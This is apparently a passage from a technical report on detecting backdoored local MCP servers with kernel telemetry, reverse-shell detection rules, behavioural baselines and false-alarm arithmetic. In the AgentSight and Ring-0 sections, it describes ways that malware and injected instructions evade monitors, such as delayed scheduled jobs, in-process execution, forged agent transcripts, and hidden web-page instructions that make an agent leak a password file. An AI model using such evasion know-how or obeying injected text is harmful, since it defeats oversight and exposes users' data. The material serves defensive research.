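Programs need the kernel to start other programs, open files and connect to other machines. A monitor that records these actions in the kernel covers every program, whatever language it is written in.

On Linux, the dominant monitoring method is eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and can't corrupt memory. The program then runs whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process start, and sends a record of it to software outside the kernel that stores or assesses it.

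*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compared eBPF with older monitoring methods. Attaching to each process the way a debugger does is slow. Linux's built-in audit system handles a constant stream of events less well, and a faulty kernel module can crash the machine. Only eBPF rated well on all three of efficiency, coverage and safety. In the tests, the most efficient type of eBPF program added 0.76% to the processor time of a network workload, 1.15% to one that started many processes and 8.12% to one that wrote 50,000 files. Each test recorded only one kind of event, so a full monitor would probably add more.

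A monitoring tool that copies the details of a request as the program submits them may record details that the kernel never acts on, because the program can still change them. Houssel and colleagues found that 69% of Linux's system calls are open to this problem. Records made at the kernel's later security checks are more reliable because the kernel has its own copy of the details by then.

Kernel collection also helps protect the monitor. By default, only privileged users can load eBPF programs, and a local MCP server normally runs with the user's ordinary permissions, so a backdoor in the server would have to gain administrator rights before it could tamper with the collection.

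### Endpoint agents and Windows

Many people run MCP servers on macOS or Windows laptops. Organizations usually monitor these laptops with an endpoint security agent, a program that collects records on each computer and sends them to a central service, which compares them with rules. For example, Elastic's rule *Node.js Pre or Post-Install Script Execution* detects npm install scripts on Linux and macOS, using records from Elastic's, CrowdStrike's or SentinelOne's agent. The rule runs every five minutes, so an alert may come several minutes after the script starts, which is enough time for an attacker to run a few commands.

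On Windows, Sysmon logs each new process with its full command line and that of its parent. According to Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview*, it is now an optional feature of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025. It doesn't analyse what it records, so an organization needs other software to do that.

The version of Sysmon built into Windows is off by default, as the Windows Insider Blog notes, and enabling it does not turn on logging of network connections. Without connection logging, the log could show a shell starting under an MCP server but not that the server was also connected to an unknown machine.

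### Signs of a reverse shell

The most specific sign of a reverse shell is a shell whose input and output lead to a network connection. When a person opens a terminal window, the shell's standard streams connect to the keyboard and screen. When a program starts a shell to run a command, they usually connect to that program through a channel inside the computer. In the simplest kind of reverse shell, they connect directly to the attacker's machine over the network.

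An outbound connection alone may not reveal a reverse shell. In a Sysdig demonstration, the test container did nothing but sleep, so any outside connection was suspicious. Sysdig notes that the reverse shell would have been hard to pick out in a container that made ordinary network requests.

A rule about streams can still be noisy. An early Falco rule raised an alert whenever a process redirected one of its standard streams to a network connection. Some harmless programs do this too, and a single reverse shell could set off several alerts. Pellitteri and Susini's team at Sysdig therefore wrote a rule that waits for a shell to start, then checks whether the shell's input leads to the same connection as its output or error stream (*Hunting reverse shells*, 2025). A rule in Aqua Security's Tracee monitor still looks for the redirection itself. *Standard I/O Over Socket*, Aqua's description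 of that rule, rates the behaviour as a high threat but lists remote administration and remote debugging as legitimate causes.

Checking only the shell's streams is not enough for MCP servers, because a server can hold the outside connection itself and pass data to and from the shell over a local channel. According to Pellitteri and Susini, Node.js programs often do this through a pair of connected local sockets. The shell's streams then lead to the server, as they would for any command, and only the server's own records show the outside connection. To recognize the pattern, a monitor has to link the connection, the local channel and the start of the shell. Some backdoors don't start a shell and instead directly launch each program the attacker asks for. The sign is then a series of unrelated commands from a process with a long-lived outside connection.

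That connection is itself a warning sign, especially when it goes to a numeric address that the program never looked up by name. The mcp-runcommand-server packages all connected to such an address. But database clients and chat programs also keep connections open for hours, and software on office networks often uses numeric addresses. According to Falco, network rules "can often provide the only definitive evidence" but are hard to use because of the noise. Its rule for connections outside an approved list is deprecated and off by default.

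A shell started by a package installer is a weaker sign, because npm itself uses a shell to run install scripts. Elastic's scoring reflects this, with a risk score of 47 out of 100 for its rule covering any npm install script and 99 when its agent has raised a separate alert about a process that descends from a package installation.

A connection that outlives its installer is more suspicious. Most install scripts exit when they finish, but the keyv worm left a detached copy of itself running. Once the installer exits, the operating system assigns the remaining process a new parent, so the process list no longer shows that npm started it. The monitor therefore has to save the ancestry when the process starts. Detection.FYI's *Elastic Defend Alert from Package Manager Install Ancestry* shows how an investigator can use the saved ancestry to find the original install command.

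### A rule for installation

The following rule should raise an alert when all three conditions are true:

- A process descends from npm, pnpm, pip or uv, and it started before the package's own program did.
- The process has a connection to an address that isn't on a list of package registries and approved download sites.
- A shell's input and output lead to that connection, directly or through another process, or the connection is still open one minute after the installation ended.

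The minute is only a starting value, and an organization would have to adjust it to its own software.

The rule would catch the `preinstall` shell in `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`, whether or not it kept running after installation. It would also catch the keyv worm's detached copy if it was still connected after a minute. The same logic applies to Python source builds. Splunk's *Data Source* lists a detection for network traffic during a Python package build and another for packages that add a Python start-up file during installation.

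The first condition needs its second part because of `npx`. When a host launches a server with `npx`, `npx` stays running as the server's ancestor. If the rule treated everything below `npx` as installation, the server would count as installation for as long as it ran, and the one-minute limit would never start. The rule therefore has to treat installation as over when the package's own program starts.

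Ordinary installations can still cause false alarms. Some packages leave a background service running that checks for updates. Elastic's *Curl or Wget Spawned via Node.js* gives the example of install scripts that use a shell to download files. Such scripts would trigger a rule that looked only for a shell and a connection. They should not trigger a rule that also checks where the shell's input and output lead, because the download tool opens the connection and the shell's input and output still lead back to the installer.

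The rule can't catch a payload that waits until the server starts. It also misses installations on other machines, such as the build server that prepared a container image. Code that steals a few files and disconnects within seconds meets only the first two conditions. If an install script creates a scheduled job, the system's scheduler starts the payload later, so the payload no longer descends from npm and only the record of the new job connects them.

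### A rule for a running server

The second rule covers the time after the server has started, and again all three conditions must be true:

- A shell, or a series of commands, descends from a local MCP server.
- Its input and output lead to an outside address, directly or through the server's process.
- No tool call explains it, because no call contained that command or because the shell is still running after the server replied.

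This would catch the runtime shell Koi describes and the shells the three Python packages opened at launch. It would also catch the remote shell in dforge-mcp if the monitor identifies the later stages as descendants of the server.

Pellitteri and Susini report that remote terminals in Visual Studio Code and the server components of Cursor and Windsurf can falsely trigger reverse-shell rules. They describe the overall false-alarm rate as low but give no figure. These programs are also MCP hosts, so the rule should cover only activity that starts from the MCP server's process. Even then, some MCP servers will cause false alarms. A tool for managing remote machines can legitimately connect a shell to an outside address, and a terminal tool may keep one shell open across many calls.

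The rule depends on new processes being started, so it can't detect commands that the attacker runs inside the server's own process. A Node.js server can download JavaScript and execute it without starting another program, as the `@kolbo/mcp` loader could. The monitor would then have only the connection and any file access as evidence. The same is true of a server that steals data and sends it to a service the organization has approved.

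A detection rule can miss a reverse shell if it expects events in a different order. Elastic's Linux rule looks for a network event followed by the start of a shell. An older version, *Potential Reverse Shell*, required both within one second, which helped exclude unrelated events. Koi describes the runtime backdoor as starting the shell and then opening the connection. If that is the real order, the Elastic rule might not have matched.

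### A server whose job is to run commands

`@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server` is a hard case because it is advertised as a tool for starting shells. In an example from Tetragon, a Node.js application that starts a shell is suspicious, and Falco has a general rule for shells below non-shell programs in the process tree. Both checks make sense for a web server, but here they would flag every legitimate use of the tool.

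The table compares one legitimate command with the runtime backdoor, following Koi's account, in which the backdoor opens when the server starts.

| | Legitimate command | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | The host sends a `tools/call` request | The host launches the server |
| Process start | The server starts a shell and gives it one command | The server starts a hidden interactive shell |
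| Shell's input and output | Lead to the server, which returns the result to the host | Lead to the attacker, directly or through the server |
| Outside connection | None, unless the command needs one | To 45.115.38.27 |
| End | The shell exits when the command finishes | The shell stays open while the server runs |
| Messages to and from the host | A request and a reply | None about the shell |

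The process records look much alike because in both cases a Node.js process starts a shell under the user's account, with the host as an ancestor. The command line is a small clue, since a shell that runs one command normally has that command among its arguments and an interactive shell doesn't.

A monitor can better tell a legitimate command from the backdoor by checking how the shell is connected to the network. A legitimate command may use the network, for instance when the user asks the assistant to download a code repository, but the download program opens that connection, and the shell's own input and output still lead to the server. In the backdoor, what the attacker sends over the connection becomes the shell's input. If the server relays the data, the monitor has to notice that the server itself holds an outside connection. A tool that only runs local commands has no obvious need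 for one.

How long a process runs is also a useful signal, with exceptions. Most commands finish within seconds or minutes, whereas the backdoor's shell waits for the attacker for as long as the server runs. A web server that a user asks the assistant to start for testing, for example, would also outlive its tool call, but the monitor would have a record of that call.

If the shell opens at launch, the clearest difference is that the host has not yet called a tool. Checkmarx's description doesn't rule out that the backdoor runs only when the model calls `run_command`. In that case, a monitor that compared only start times might attribute the backdoor to the user's command. It would still have other evidence, because one call would have started two shells, and one would still be running after the server replied.

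A matching tool call doesn't prove that a shell is harmless. If hostile text misleads the model into requesting a command that opens a reverse shell, the call and the shell will match. The attack would still be visible in the text of the call or in the shell's connection.

### What a log of MCP messages leaves out

Some tools record the messages between hosts and servers. *MCPSpy*, for example, uses eBPF to capture these JSON-RPC messages as they pass through the kernel. It can show a host's request for the list of tools, its later call to `run_command`, and the server's replies.

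For the backdoor in the table, the log would contain nothing unusual, because the attacker's commands travel over a separate connection. Whether a tool would notice the backdoor depends on what it collects, not on how deep in the system it works. *MCPSpy* and Tetragon both use the kernel, but *MCPSpy* collects messages, while Tetragon collects data on processes and connections.

Approval prompts in the host also miss a shell that opens at launch. Gaire and colleagues identify a similar gap in filters on the model, which can't detect what a tool does after the model calls it.

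A message log may also be unreliable if the software under suspicion can change it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that three command-line AI agents each keep their transcript in files that their own tools can modify. All three accepted a forged entry as a user message when they resumed a session. A local MCP server normally runs under the same account as the host, so a malicious one could probably edit the host's log files. Collecting the messages independently and sending them promptly to another machine is safer.

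### Joining messages to system records

System records show that a shell started and connected to an address, but not whether the user asked for it. Joining them with the tool-call log lets a rule check each new process under a server against the calls made to it.

Suppose a host launches the server at 9:00:00. The server starts a shell one second later and connects to an unknown address. The first tool call arrives at 9:20:00, a second shell runs the requested command, and the server replies at 9:20:02. The message log alone shows one normal call. The system log shows two shells from a program that is supposed to start shells. Together, the logs show that the first shell started without a tool call and has been running for more than twenty minutes.

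Matching by time works in this example but fails on a busy server, which may handle many requests at once. *Auditing MCP*, a set of slides from MCP Dev Summit, points out that the kernel tracks process numbers but not which MCP request a process serves. The design in the slides uses a table that links request numbers to processes, and looks up the request whenever a process opens an outside connection. To save work, it skips processes that are not in the table. That makes sense for auditing tool calls, but it could skip the backdoor described here, because a shell that opens at launch belongs to no request. A monitor for backdoors therefore needs to keep the unmatched processes.

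*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that links the messages an AI agent sends to its model with the agent's system activity. The tool uses eBPF to capture the messages before the agent encrypts them, then matches them to later actions by process ancestry, timing within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and shared file names, addresses or commands. A second language model reviews the combined record. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions made an agent send out a password file. The tool reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. The tool slowed three programming tasks by 2.9% on average.

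Process ancestry and timing both fail to link a reverse shell to an agent if the attack pauses. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which an agent created a scheduled job that opened a reverse shell an hour later. A log of prompts and tool calls would contain the creation of the job, but the shell and its connection would appear only in system records, which would not contain the request behind them. AgentSight collects both kinds of record, but only for the agent and its descendants, and in this case the system's scheduler started the shell, long after the matching window had closed.

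AgentLoupe avoids this by labeling each exchange with the model and passing the label on to the resulting processes and files. When the agent wrote the script for the scheduled job, the file received the label, and the shell that later ran the script inherited it, so AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the original request. The tool slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%.

Bao and colleagues demonstrated only one staged attack of this kind and haven't measured how often the labels are wrong or missing. The attack also started from a request to the model, which a backdoored MCP server doesn't need. A shell that opens while the host is launching the server would presumably have no label, but neither would the many harmless processes on the computer that have nothing to do with the model. A missing label is therefore useful evidence only when the process record also shows that the shell descends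 from an MCP server.

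## Comparing behaviour with a baseline

A rule for reverse shells catches only behaviour that someone described in advance. Anomaly detection compares a program's behaviour with a baseline, a description of how the program normally behaves, and raises an alert when the two differ by more than a set amount. This could expose a backdoor that matches no rule. But MCP servers often change for harmless reasons, and backdoors are rare enough that most alerts are likely to be false.

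### From records to an alert

To monitor a newly added server, the defender first chooses the features, which are the measurable facts to compare with the baseline. *MCPShield* (2026), a proposed defence for AI agents, uses a fixed list that includes new domains, direct connections to new IP addresses, process starts and reads of sensitive files. A monitor can't detect a change in something it doesn't record, so one that recorded only network addresses would miss a new scheduled job.

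The defender then sets the baseline, usually by recording what the server does for a while. Over two weeks, the weather server might contact one weather service, read its own settings and start no other programs. Each server needs its own baseline because many are Node.js programs, and a shared Node.js profile would let the weather server do whatever a command-running server does. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025) describes a Linux monitor that keeps a separate activity profile for each process or container.

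Next, the monitor scores how far recent behaviour is from the baseline. For counts, a common score is the difference from the average divided by the usual variation. If a server averages 40 connections a day, give or take 5, a day with 55 scores three. When a server starts a shell for the first time, there is no average to compare with, so the defender has to decide how much weight to give it. *MCPShield* gives a language model a summary of the baseline period and of recent activity and asks for a score from 1 to 5. It also tells the model that new domains can be harmless.

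Finally, the defender sets a threshold above which a score becomes an alert. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but raises more false alarms, and the tolerable rate of false alarms depends on how many packages there are to check. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) ran a detector for malicious Python packages at two different settings for 37 days. For the maintainers of PyPI, who had 91,949 packages to check, it aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about two false alarms a day. For a software company with only 1,596 packages to check, it accepted a rate of up to 10%, and the company's staff still had only 1.24 false alarms a day to review.

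### The server's own past

The most obvious baseline is the same server's past behaviour. It is suited to detecting malicious updates, in which a previously harmless package begins to do something new.

In *You Can Run But You Can't Hide*, Ohm, Pohl and Boes (2023) tested a baseline taken from code. Their program reads the code of the last trusted version of a Node.js package and lists the built-in functions that the package uses, such as those for opening files or network connections. A modified copy of Node.js then blocks later versions of the package from using any other built-in functions.

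The researchers tried this on ten npm packages that had received malicious updates. It stopped nine of the attacks, and they couldn't trigger the tenth. One of the nine, kraken-api 0.1.8, opened a reverse shell, which needed functions for network connections and for starting processes, and the previous version had used neither.

But the method had a high rate of false alarms. Among the 1,000 npm packages that other packages depend on most, 14.7% of patch updates, which should only fix bugs, also needed something new, as did about 40% of minor updates and 62% of major ones. Ohm and colleagues conclude that their method probably blocks too much even for patch updates.

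The method would probably also have missed the update to `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`, because the package's clean versions already started processes. Ohm and colleagues point out that processes started by a package run outside the restrictions, so a package allowed to start them can in effect do anything.

MCP servers change a lot too. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 21,643 of them and found that half of those with several versions had changed what they advertise to clients, and that 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. A baseline may well be out of date after several months, although neither finding shows that a server's processes or connections changed.

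Pinning the version doesn't fully solve this. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same tool calls over several weeks on 16 servers whose versions stayed the same, and the answers from seven tools still drifted. Another tool, which lists the folders a file server may use, gave a different answer because the researchers' own computer had changed. A monitor can therefore flag a difference that neither an attacker nor the server's developer caused.

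### The server's declared purpose

A second baseline is what the server is supposed to do. In *AgentBound* (2025), each server comes with a file that lists the permissions it needs, the user approves the list, and a container blocks everything else. If a weather server lists only the address of its weather service, a reverse shell to any other address fails. The main advantage over a baseline built from the server's past behaviour is that this one works from the first launch.

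However, this depends on who writes the list of permissions. An attacker can request broad network access and give a plausible reason. A server that runs commands has to request permission to start shells. The three malicious Python packages even mentioned their automatic connection in the README. User approval may not help much, since Ohm and colleagues cite research in which people ignored permission requests or didn't understand them.

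A defender can also compare a server's description with its code, as *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) does for each tool separately. The paper notes that a tool's real behaviour is often spread across helper functions and calls to outside services, which makes it hard to collect. A shell in the start-up code is also hard to detect this way, because it belongs to no tool and so has no description to compare it with.

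### Similar servers

The third option is to compare a weather server with other weather servers. If twenty of them contact only a weather service and another also starts a shell, that one is worth investigating, even on its first day.

This fails for unusual servers, which have no close relatives and will look strange even if they are harmless. It can also fail if the relatives share the fault. When an attacker takes over a popular library, as happened with keyv, many servers may start behaving badly in the same way. Attackers also publish near-copies of their own packages. Comparing `mcp-runcommand-server` with `mcp-runcommand-server2` and `mcp-runcmd-server` would have shown all three connecting to the same address at launch.

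| Baseline | Works best against | Backdoor present from the first run | Other main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server's own past | Malicious updates | Becomes part of normal behaviour | Harmless updates look suspicious |
| Declared purpose | Behaviour the server has no reason for | Detectable, unless the declaration covers it | The attacker may write the declaration |
| Similar servers | A server that stands out from its kind | Detectable, unless the others share it | Unusual servers have nothing to be compared with |

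### When the backdoor was there first

If someone first installed `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server` at version 1.0.6 and a monitor spent two weeks learning its normal behaviour, the baseline would include the backdoor. According to Koi, the server opens a shell to 45.115.38.27 at every launch, so the monitor would not raise an alert for that connection. If the publisher later removed the backdoor, the missing connection would be a deviation from the baseline.

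A defender could take the baseline from an older version known to be clean. According to *Operational Runtime Behavior Mining for Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (2026), methods for spotting suspicious updates often rely on pairing the update with a clean version. A package that was malicious from its first release has no clean version to compare it with.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that hosts verify a server's identity cryptographically before a monitor records its first baseline, so that an attacker cannot substitute another server for the monitor to learn from. A malicious publisher can still pass this check with its own server. The safest course is therefore to keep the rules for reverse shells active during the learning period, so that the monitor never learns to treat a reverse shell as normal behaviour.

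### Measured results on Python packages

The largest relevant measurements are in *QUT-DV25* (Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues, 2025), from Queensland University of Technology and Edith Cowan University. The researchers installed 14,271 Python packages, 7,127 of them malicious, on 16 Raspberry Pi computers in an isolated network. They used eBPF to record file access, connections, system calls and other activity during installation and for 120 seconds afterwards, then reduced each recording to 36 features.

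The researchers trained machine-learning models on labelled examples of both kinds. The models compared each new package with thousands of others, rather than with a baseline for one server. The researchers used 70% of the packages for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the final test. The table shows the results for a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers also trained random forests on the same packages' code and on details such as their descriptions and authors.

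| Evidence | Malicious packages detected | Clean packages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 95.3% | 3.2% |
| Code | 93.4% | 2.9% |
| Package details | 83.0% | 13.9% |

Detection based on behaviour found slightly more malware than detection based on code, but raised slightly more false alarms. The paper's text pairs a 96.36% detection rate with a 1.74% false alarm rate, but in its results these figures belong to two different models.

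*DySec* (Mehedi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector built on the same data, but two of its figures look better than they should. Its false-positive rate of 1.6% counts false alarms as a share of all the packages tested, including the malicious ones. As a share of clean packages, the rate is the same 3.2%. *DySec* also reports 78.65% fewer missed malicious packages than a method that reads code, but in the main test the misses fell from 74 to 52, or about 30%. The larger reduction matches only a smaller trial, in a comparison with one of the weaker versions of the code-reading method.

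That trial used 500 popular packages and 500 recently exposed malicious ones. DySec missed 19 malicious packages and raised 13 false alarms. The researchers looked more closely at 11 supposedly clean packages that it had flagged and judged six to be malicious. PyPI removed four of the six but kept PySocks, which relays network traffic, and escposprinter, which includes Netcat, a network tool that attackers often use to open backdoors. An MCP server that runs commands is similarly hard to classify, because its normal behaviour can resemble a backdoor's.

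The results provide little evidence about runtime shells. DySec's published procedure installs each package with pip and records for 120 seconds, but does not import the package or start its program. The three Python packages that connected to 45.115.38.27 at launch would therefore probably not have connected during the recording. One of the strongest signs of malware in the data was a program that opens a port, waits for a connection and then starts another program. A reverse shell would leave a different sequence because it connects outwards.

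The researchers chose a 120-second window after watching 64 high-risk packages for up to ten minutes and seeing nothing new after the second minute. That window is reasonable for their collection, but far too short to catch a delayed payload like SANDWORM_MODE's.

### From test machines to working ones

A Raspberry Pi that only installs one package has little other activity that could be confused with malware. A developer's laptop also runs a browser, an editor, several MCP servers and build tools, many of which start shells and download files. Accuracy measured on test machines may not carry over to such a laptop. Mehedi and colleagues also warn that their setup may miss attacks that require Windows or macOS, particular arguments or user action.

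Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to real conditions in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*. They replayed seven supply-chain attacks on Windows, Linux and container systems while scripts imitated ordinary work such as browsing, downloads and software updates. Traces of one attack, which used npm packages, appeared in 51 of 188,270 log records (0.03%).

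The best single log source recovered fewer than 40% of the expected attack steps, and combining two well-chosen sources improved this by a factor of about 1.6. Adding more sources helped less than choosing the right pair. The matching rules were deliberately cautious, so a better detector might recover more steps from the same logs. The background activity was simulated, and activity in a real office is probably messier.

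None of these studies measured how well a monitor finds backdoored MCP servers on computers that people were using for their own work.

### SHIELD and the TrustShiftProbe experiment

A baseline for an MCP server can also come from its responses to tool calls. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) studies servers that respond correctly at first and later start returning manipulated data. Its defence, SHIELD, sits between the server and the AI agent. It learns a baseline of normal responses from the early calls in a session and compares later responses with that baseline.

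SHIELD checks each response in up to three stages. The first looks for obvious structural changes, such as an empty result from a tool that used to return data. The second looks for numbers far outside their earlier range, added or missing fields, and unusual record counts. In the third, a language model compares the response with an early example and with the user's task. If any stage raises a serious enough flag, SHIELD blocks the response and sends the agent an error.

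The researchers built 360 tasks covering nine attack types and ran them on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. An attack usually counted as successful if the model's final answer adopted the false data. SHIELD cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 69.5% to 42.7%. SHIELD worked best when the manipulation disturbed the response's structure or values. It did poorly when the server returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share price. Those attacks succeeded 74.0% of the time with SHIELD and 90.6% without it.

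SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of clean responses on average, and its overall accuracy was 66.2%. Because an agent makes many calls, these false alarms add up. If errors were independent, ten clean calls would have about a 55% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster in certain tools, so the real figure may be lower.

SHIELD almost certainly couldn't detect a reverse shell that leaves the server's responses unchanged. It examines only tool results, session history and message structure, and doesn't record processes, connections or files. If a shell opened at launch slowed the server slightly, the baseline would already include that delay by the first tool call. SHIELD might detect something only if the attacker used the shell to change what the server returns.

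SHIELD also builds a new baseline in each session, so if a malicious update arrives between sessions, SHIELD can learn the malicious behaviour as normal from the first call. Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge a form of this problem, noting that an immediate attack may poison the baseline, whereas a delayed one leaves clean examples for comparison.

### Why most alerts would be false

Because backdoors are rare, most of a monitor's alerts can be false, as with package scanners such as GuardDog. Suppose, for illustration, that an organization has 10,000 installed servers, 5 of them backdoored, and a monitor that detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean servers. On average, the monitor would raise 4.5 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 4% of alerts would be correct.

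The share of alerts that are correct is called precision:

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the share of servers that are backdoored. When *b* is 0.0005, even a small *f* means that most alerts are false. If DySec's results carried over to the same 10,000 servers, it would raise about 320 false alerts and its precision would fall to about 1.5%.

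A second signal can raise precision. Suppose it also detects 90% of backdoors but wrongly flags 10% of clean servers, and the organization investigates only servers that both signals flag. If the signals are independent, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. That leaves about 4 true alerts and 10 false ones, which raises precision to about 29%, but the pair catches 81% of backdoors instead of 90%.

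The improvement depends heavily on the two signals being independent. If one signal is a new outside address and the other is a new child process, a harmless update that adds a download feature can trigger both. In the worst case, the second signal would fire on every clean server that the first had flagged, leaving 4 true alerts and 100 false ones, which is slightly worse than using the first signal alone. If it fired on half of those servers, precision would be about 7%.

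The second signal should therefore be judged by how often it fires on clean servers that the first has already flagged, since its false-alarm rate across all servers can be misleading. Signals from different kinds of evidence, such as the shell's connection and the record of tool calls, are more likely to be independent than signals from the same process log. Attackers can also break independence, since a backdoor that runs entirely inside the server's process may avoid several signals at once.

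The calculation covers one judgement per server, so a monitor that judged every server again each week could produce about 100 false alerts a week. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites an estimate that analysts of Python packages have to inspect more than 4,000 false alerts a week, and warns that this workload leads organizations to turn their tools off or loosen the settings.

### postmark-mcp and theft through the normal channel

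The package postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through the commercial service Postmark. Its publisher had copied the code from Postmark's official GitHub project and released it on npm under the same name. According to Koi, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. In September 2025, Koi reported that version 1.0.16 had added one line that blind-copied every email to an outside address. This gave the publisher a copy of each message, including any passwords or invoices.

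A monitor of processes and connections would have found almost nothing unusual, because the server started no shell and would have contacted the same email service as before. Postmark would have delivered the extra copies from its own machines. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) explains that a monitor in the kernel records low-level requests, such as a connection or a write, but not actions such as "send email". It also can't read encrypted traffic without further help, and that traffic would normally contain the added address.

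None of the three baselines does much better with these records. An update from 1.0.15 to 1.0.16 would have left the server's list of processes and addresses unchanged. Sending email was the server's declared purpose, and other email servers do it too. The method Ohm and colleagues tested would probably also have allowed the line, because adding a recipient needs no new built-in function.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues give postmark-mcp as a real example of the threat they study. But SHIELD inspects what a server returns, and postmark-mcp stole emails by adding a recipient when it sent them. SHIELD would have had nothing to flag unless the returned confirmation listed that recipient.

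A defender could have compared the recipients in each tool call with those in the email service's records and found one extra recipient on every message. Koi recommends searching email logs for the domain `giftshop.club`, which finds past copies now that the address is known. Comparing recipients would have worked without knowing the address, but somebody has to write such a check for each kind of tool.

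The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but installed copies kept working. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily, based on a rough figure of 300 affected organizations and a guess of 10 to 50 emails a day from each.

### Claims by companies that sell monitoring

Koi credits the discovery to its risk engine, which it says caught the change as soon as version 1.0.16 introduced it. The same post contrasts the engine with traditional security tools and promotes Koi's product for blocking suspicious packages. The discovery was real and useful, but Koi doesn't say how many harmless updates the engine also flagged, or whether the engine ran the package or compared the code of the two versions. Koi reports that nothing else changed in the release, so anyone who compared the files could have found the line.

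Many claims for monitoring have this problem, including Sysdig's for its reverse-shell rule. Companies that sell monitoring have the most data on real attacks, but they also have a reason to publish the successes and leave out the false alarms. Academic studies more often report the rates of both, though mostly from test machines.

An organization can measure false alarms by trying a product on its own computers for a month. The trial will probably contain no real backdoor, so measuring the detection rate requires a planted example, such as a test server that opens a harmless connection to one of the organization's own machines. The organization should install this server both before and after the monitor starts learning.

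## Dividing the work between scanning, isolation and monitoring

Scanning and monitoring help only if they detect a backdoor, while script blocking and isolation limit what a package can do, whatever its code contains.

### Which control stops which payload

The table assumes a local MCP server from npm on an ordinary laptop. Script blocking means npm 12's defaults. Isolation means a container or restricted account, used from installation onward, that holds none of the user's files and can connect only to listed addresses. Monitoring means the two reverse-shell rules described earlier, plus someone who reads the alerts. "Prevents" means the attacker never gets a working shell.

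| Payload | Scanning before use | Script blocking | Isolation with egress control | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install-time shell | Usually detects: the script is in the package description, and a test run triggers it | Prevents, unless the user has approved the script | Prevents: the attacker's address isn't on the list | Detects, often after the attacker has connected |
| Launch-time shell | Detects if the scanner reads the source code or starts the server | Misses: no install script runs | Prevents, for the same reason | Detects: a shell starts with no tool call to explain it |
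| Shell opened by a tool call | May detect by reading the code; a test run misses it unless it calls that tool | Misses | Prevents, for the same reason | Detects, with more difficulty, because a real call was in progress |
| Delayed payload | May detect by reading the code; a short test run misses it | Prevents only if an install script was meant to plant it | Prevents the connection whenever it comes | Detects once the payload acts |
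| Malicious update | Misses unless somebody scans the new version | Prevents only if the update relies on an install script | Prevents a shell to a new address; misses theft through an allowed service | Detects a new shell; misses theft through an allowed service |

Version 1.0.6 of `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server` belongs in three rows, as a malicious update with an install-time shell and, on Koi's account, a launch-time shell.

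Isolation does best because it can block the outgoing connection that every reverse shell needs. This result depends on a short list of allowed addresses. If a server has to fetch any web page the user names, the list has to allow almost every address, and a reverse shell can connect out too.

Isolation also gives no warning by itself. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, note that isolation tools limit the damage from a component that may already be compromised but don't detect malicious intent. A defender can get a warning by sending records of refused connections to the monitor. A weather server that tries to reach an unknown numeric IP address is worth investigating even if the attempt fails.

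For each of 49 attack types, *MCP-DPT* also names the earliest layer that could prevent the attack and a fallback. It explains that malicious updates are hard to stop early because a registry can judge only the description and other fixed details that a publisher submits. If a server turns malicious after approval, that behaviour is visible only when the server runs on the user's side. The paper also rates 13 defences by which attacks they could stop, judging from their designs without running the attacks against them. None covered more than 38% of the attacks that the host should handle first.

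### How much can happen before the alert

The axios attack of March 2026 shows how long an alert can take, even with professional monitoring. axios is a JavaScript library for web requests with over 100 million downloads a week. An attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and published a version with one new dependency, whose `postinstall` script installed a remote-control program. The attack didn't target MCP, but a server that accepted the newest axios 1.x release would have installed the same program. The security company Huntress published this timeline from its customers' computers:

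| Time on March 31 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:05:41 | The security company Socket's automated detection flags the new dependency as malware |
| 00:21:58 | The attacker publishes the malicious axios 1.14.1 |
| 00:23:27 | First infection on a computer that Huntress monitors, a Mac |
| 00:58:05 | First infected Windows computer |
| 01:49 | A Huntress analyst flags the same odd program on several customers' Windows computers |
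| 02:56 | Huntress staff share the first public warning |
| About 03:30 | npm removes the malicious versions |

The analyst noticed the attack about 85 minutes after the first infection and 51 minutes after the first Windows infection. EG-FinCIRT's *Supply Chain Attack of Axios NPM package* (2026), a notice from a response team for Egypt's financial sector, reports that the whole compromise took about 15 seconds. The malware then contacted the attacker's server every 60 seconds, so the first infected Mac could have received commands about 85 times before anyone raised the alarm.

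Windows victims may have had more time. Huntress describes the same 60-second loop on Windows, but Datadog's Christophe Tafani-Dereeper (2026) found in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* that the Windows script never called the function containing the loop. The script was set to download itself again at each login, though, which would have let the attacker supply a corrected version.

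The delay also limits the usefulness of the installation rule described earlier. One of its conditions is met only when a connection has stayed open for a minute after the installation ended, and a 15-second compromise is over by then.

Socket flagged the dependency 16 minutes before the malicious axios release was published. The warning came early enough to prevent every infection, but an ordinary `npm install` didn't check for it. A package manager that held back new releases for a day would have skipped both packages, whether or not a scanner had flagged them.

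### Monitoring that reports and monitoring that blocks

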